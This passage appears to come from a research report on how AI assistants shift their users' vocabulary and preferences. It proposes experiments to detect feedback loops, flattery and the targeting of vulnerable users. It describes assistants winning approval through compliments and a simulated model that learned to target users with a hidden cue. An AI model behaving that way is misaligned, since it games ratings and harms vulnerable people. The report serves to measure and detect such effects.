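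Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favours disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each, and selected the answer that the reward model scored highest. If the reward model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers would grow with the number of candidates. The share hardly changed, so the reward model neither favoured disempowering answers nor reduced them much. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may be why its scores didn't show the apparent preference for disempowerment found in the raw ratings.

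### Assistants' favourite words in human writing and speech

Assistants can also affect later training data through what people publish. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) searched nearly 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 for 379 words that their group had already linked to language models in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). These are general words that could appear in any paper, such as "these", "potential" and "delves".

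For each word, they took the trend from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to predict how many later papers would contain the word if language models didn't exist. Call that predicted share h and the actual share q. If a is the share of papers written with an assistant's help, and m is the share of those papers that contain the word, then

q = (1 − a)h + am, so a = (q − h) / (m − h).

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't be more than 1, so a must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts must have had an assistant's help. Estimates that use many words together are much higher, at 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers.

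This is strong evidence that assistants have changed a large body of text that developers may use for pretraining, but not that they have changed the writers. The method assumes that unassisted writing would have followed the old trend, so if people have picked up the words themselves, it counts their papers as assisted. Suppose unassisted writers now use "these" in 40% of abstracts instead of 33%. The minimum for that word then falls from 25% to 17%. Holzwarth and colleagues think changes in people's own vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. Their estimates broadly agree with surveys in which scientists report using assistants.

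Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have changed, because nobody can paste an assistant's words into it. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 825,000 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous conversation. It compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than its control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a clear margin.

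The use of "delve" rose until mid-2024 and later fell 15% below the control in the same podcasts. By then people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o to free users. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. This suggests that people can reverse a shift once they notice it, and that less noticeable changes may last longer.

The podcasts can't show whether speakers picked up the words from an assistant, from AI-assisted articles or from other people. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Because the researchers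 chose the synonyms at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. A short conversation with a chatbot can therefore change how a person speaks, at least for a few minutes.

Vocabulary is a clear example of unrewarded drift, since neither study gives any reason to think that training favours models that spread their words more effectively. Averages may also hide who changes most. In the theoretical model in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023), people with common tastes accept an assistant's default output, people with less common tastes spend time explaining what they want, and people with the most unusual tastes work without it. The middle group's work loses the most individuality. If developers then train on the results, variety can shrink further, until enough people respond by giving more detailed instructions or no longer using the assistant.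 A study that compared only typical users with non-users would miss the middle group.

### Giving everyone the same version afterwards

Google researchers studying advertising developed a good way to measure lasting changes in users. Showing more ads on a search page earns more money in the short term, but people who see too many poor ads may learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, showed randomly chosen groups different ads for weeks, then showed everyone the same ads. Because the pages were now identical, any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked must have come from what they had learned.

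Users became more likely to click on advertisements after seeing relevant ones that led to good pages, and less likely after seeing poor ones. These findings gave Google a reason to treat its users better, and it cut the amount of advertising on its mobile search pages by half.

An assistant's developer could do the same. It could randomly assign users to a warm version or a plain version for eight weeks, then give both groups the same version for four weeks and have them choose between the same pairs of answers, one frank and one flattering. If the group that had the warm version chose the flattering answer more often, its earlier experience would be the likely cause. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point at three standard errors would take about 45,000 choices per group, which is few for a widely used assistant.

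The result would also help estimate the feedback strength in the earlier praise example, where users' taste was 1 + 0.5θ. Suppose the warm version contains one more unit of praise than the plain one, and its users end up preferring 0.1 units more praise. The feedback strength is then about 0.1, and repeated retraining would settle at 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, instead of 2. Eight weeks may be too short for the full effect, so a developer should repeat the measurement with groups exposed for longer.

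The most important confounder is people leaving. Suppose that 40% of people in both groups like flattery and that nobody's taste changes. If a fifth of those who dislike flattery stop using the warm version and nobody else leaves, 45% of its remaining users like flattery. Departures alone create this 5-point difference between the groups, which could be mistaken for a change in users' tastes. The new mix of users would still affect the next round of training data, so a developer should report this effect separately instead of just removing it. Paying a random sample of those who left to rate the same answers would show how much of the difference is due to departures.

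Saved memories are another problem, because a profile written by the warm version could make the common version behave more warmly. The developer would have to clear those profiles or switch memory off during the comparison. People might also find the common version cold at first because they aren't used to it. A preference for the warm version that disappears within days would suggest that retraining has little to amplify, whereas one that lasts for weeks would be evidence for a serious effect.

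### Measuring influence from outside

Researchers outside a company can't assign its users to different versions, but they may be able to change what volunteers see. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define what such an experiment should measure. Let z(u) be the data that person u produces now, and z_f(u) the data they would produce if the company took some other action f. Performative power is the largest average change that the company could cause:

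P = max over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where n is the number of people, the sum covers all of them, and "dist" is a chosen measure of how different two pieces of data are.

In *An Engine Not a Camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) estimated how far a search engine can steer people just by changing the order of results. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results in the background, imitating a change to the search algorithm. The researchers used data from tens of thousands of clicks and didn't need the search company's cooperation.

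A similar extension could remove compliments from an assistant's answers for a random half of volunteers. After two months, the researchers would switch the extension off and have everyone rate the same set of answers on a separate site. A difference between the two groups' ratings would show that the compliments had changed what people approve of.

Comparing group averages gives only a lower bound on performative power, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If compliments make 6% of people switch to preferring flattering answers and 4% switch to preferring frank ones, 10% of people have changed, but the averages differ by only 2 percentage points. Performative power also counts welcome changes, not just harmful ones.

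People who install a research extension may be more cautious than most users, and the extension wouldn't affect what they see in a phone app. The experiment also can't show whether the changed ratings ever reach training. It is most useful as independent evidence on whether an assistant changes people at all, since a developer has less reason to publish such evidence.

### Retraining with and without long-exposed users

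Only a developer, or an auditor with access to its data and models, could test whether changes in users alter the assistant trained on their feedback. The simplest test is to train one assistant on all users' feedback and another on the same data, but with feedback from long-exposed users replaced by an equal amount from newer users. If exposure matters, the two assistants should answer a fixed set of prompts differently.

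Long-standing users differ from new users in more than exposure. They liked the assistant enough to stay, and they may use it for different tasks. One check is to look at the ratings they gave in their first month. If they already preferred flattery then, months of exposure can't have caused that preference.

The two groups from the warm-and-plain experiment would make a better comparison, because the developer chose them at random. The developer could fit one reward model to each group's choices between the same answers, then repeat the selection test that Sharma and colleagues used, with the same 32 candidate answers for both reward models. This would take far less compute than training two assistants. If the reward models picked clearly different answers, the developer could then train an assistant with each to see how much of the difference remains after training.

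The test would give evidence of a serious effect if the gap between the two groups' reward models grew with exposure and independent judges rated the answers chosen by the warm group's model as worse. The gap would also have to be larger than the gap between reward models fitted to random halves of a single group, because some difference always arises by chance. A gap no larger than that would count against the worry, at least for the length of exposure tested. The choice of judges could confound the result, since judges who use assistants heavily may have the same altered standards as the users.

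A developer that gives user ratings little weight might find a large gap between the reward models and almost none between the finished assistants. This would mean that its users had changed, but its training process had kept most of the change out of the next model. The result wouldn't apply to a competitor that relies more on ratings.

### Fixed and reshuffled groups in model selection

A developer can also measure whether A/B tests act as an outer loop that favours changing users. It would compare the same variants in two ways at once. In the fixed half of the test, each person keeps one variant for two months, while in the reshuffled half, each person gets a randomly chosen variant every day. Hohnhold and colleagues used a similar comparison at Google to measure what people learned from advertising without waiting for the experiment to end.

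Suppose the developer looks at how often people return the next day, with these invented results.

| | Warm variant | Plain variant | Advantage of warm variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every day | 60.2% | 60.0% | 0.2 points |
| Fixed for two months | 61.0% | 60.0% | 1.0 points |

People like the warm variant slightly better on any given day, which accounts for 0.2 points. The other 0.8 points come from using it for a long time. With a million independent observations in each of the four cells, the standard error of that 0.8 is about 0.1 points, so the result would be clear. Detecting an effect of only 0.1 points, as in the earlier example of choosing among four variants, would take nearly nine million observations per cell. Repeated visits by the same person aren't independent, so the number needed would be higher.

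The test would support the worry if fixed groups repeatedly favoured a different variant from reshuffled groups, and if that variant left people worse off by some measure other than their own approval, such as how well they do a familiar task without the assistant. If fixed and reshuffled groups ranked the variants in the same order, the assistant's effect on its users would have little influence on which model the company launches.

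People need time to learn to use a good assistant well, so an advantage from long exposure isn't necessarily a sign of harm. In the reshuffled half, the variant a person used yesterday can still affect their mood today, which makes the variants look more alike than they are. The daily change in the assistant's manner may also annoy people. Reshuffling people every week would reduce some of these problems, but it would give each person longer to adapt to a variant.

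### Matched prompts with and without a cue of vulnerability

Anyone who can use an assistant can test whether it targets vulnerable people. The researcher writes pairs of messages that are identical except for one cue. For example, a man says in both messages that he wants to stop taking his antidepressants, but in one he adds that he has nobody else to talk to. Judges who can't see the cue record whether each answer encourages him to stop without seeing a doctor. Sharma and colleagues have published the prompts they used to classify disempowerment, which outside researchers could use to test for a wider range of harms. If the assistant gave the harmful answer 1% of the time without the cue and 2% with it, the researcher would need about 2,700 answers to each version to detect the difference at three standard errors.

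The judges should look for specific advice that would be harmful to both versions of the user. A good answer to an isolated person may rightly be warmer or mention a helpline, and the judges could otherwise mistake this for targeting.

A higher rate of harm with the cue would show that the assistant treats vulnerable people worse, but not that it learned to do so from user feedback. The experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which models challenged people less if they seemed closed to disagreement, had the same limitation. A developer could test whether feedback was the cause by running the matched prompts on versions of the model from before and after training on user feedback. If the gap appeared only after that training, or grew as user ratings got more weight, that would be strong evidence that the ratings had rewarded targeting. It would still be evidence of gaming, not of a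 change in users.

If the test finds no gap, that result applies only to the cues it included. Safety training may have made the assistant especially careful with obvious cues, such as a direct statement of loneliness. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target people who mentioned red objects, a cue that outsiders would be unlikely to guess. A developer could search its own feedback for phrases that often come before a thumbs-up on answers that its safety reviewers reject, and test those phrases first.
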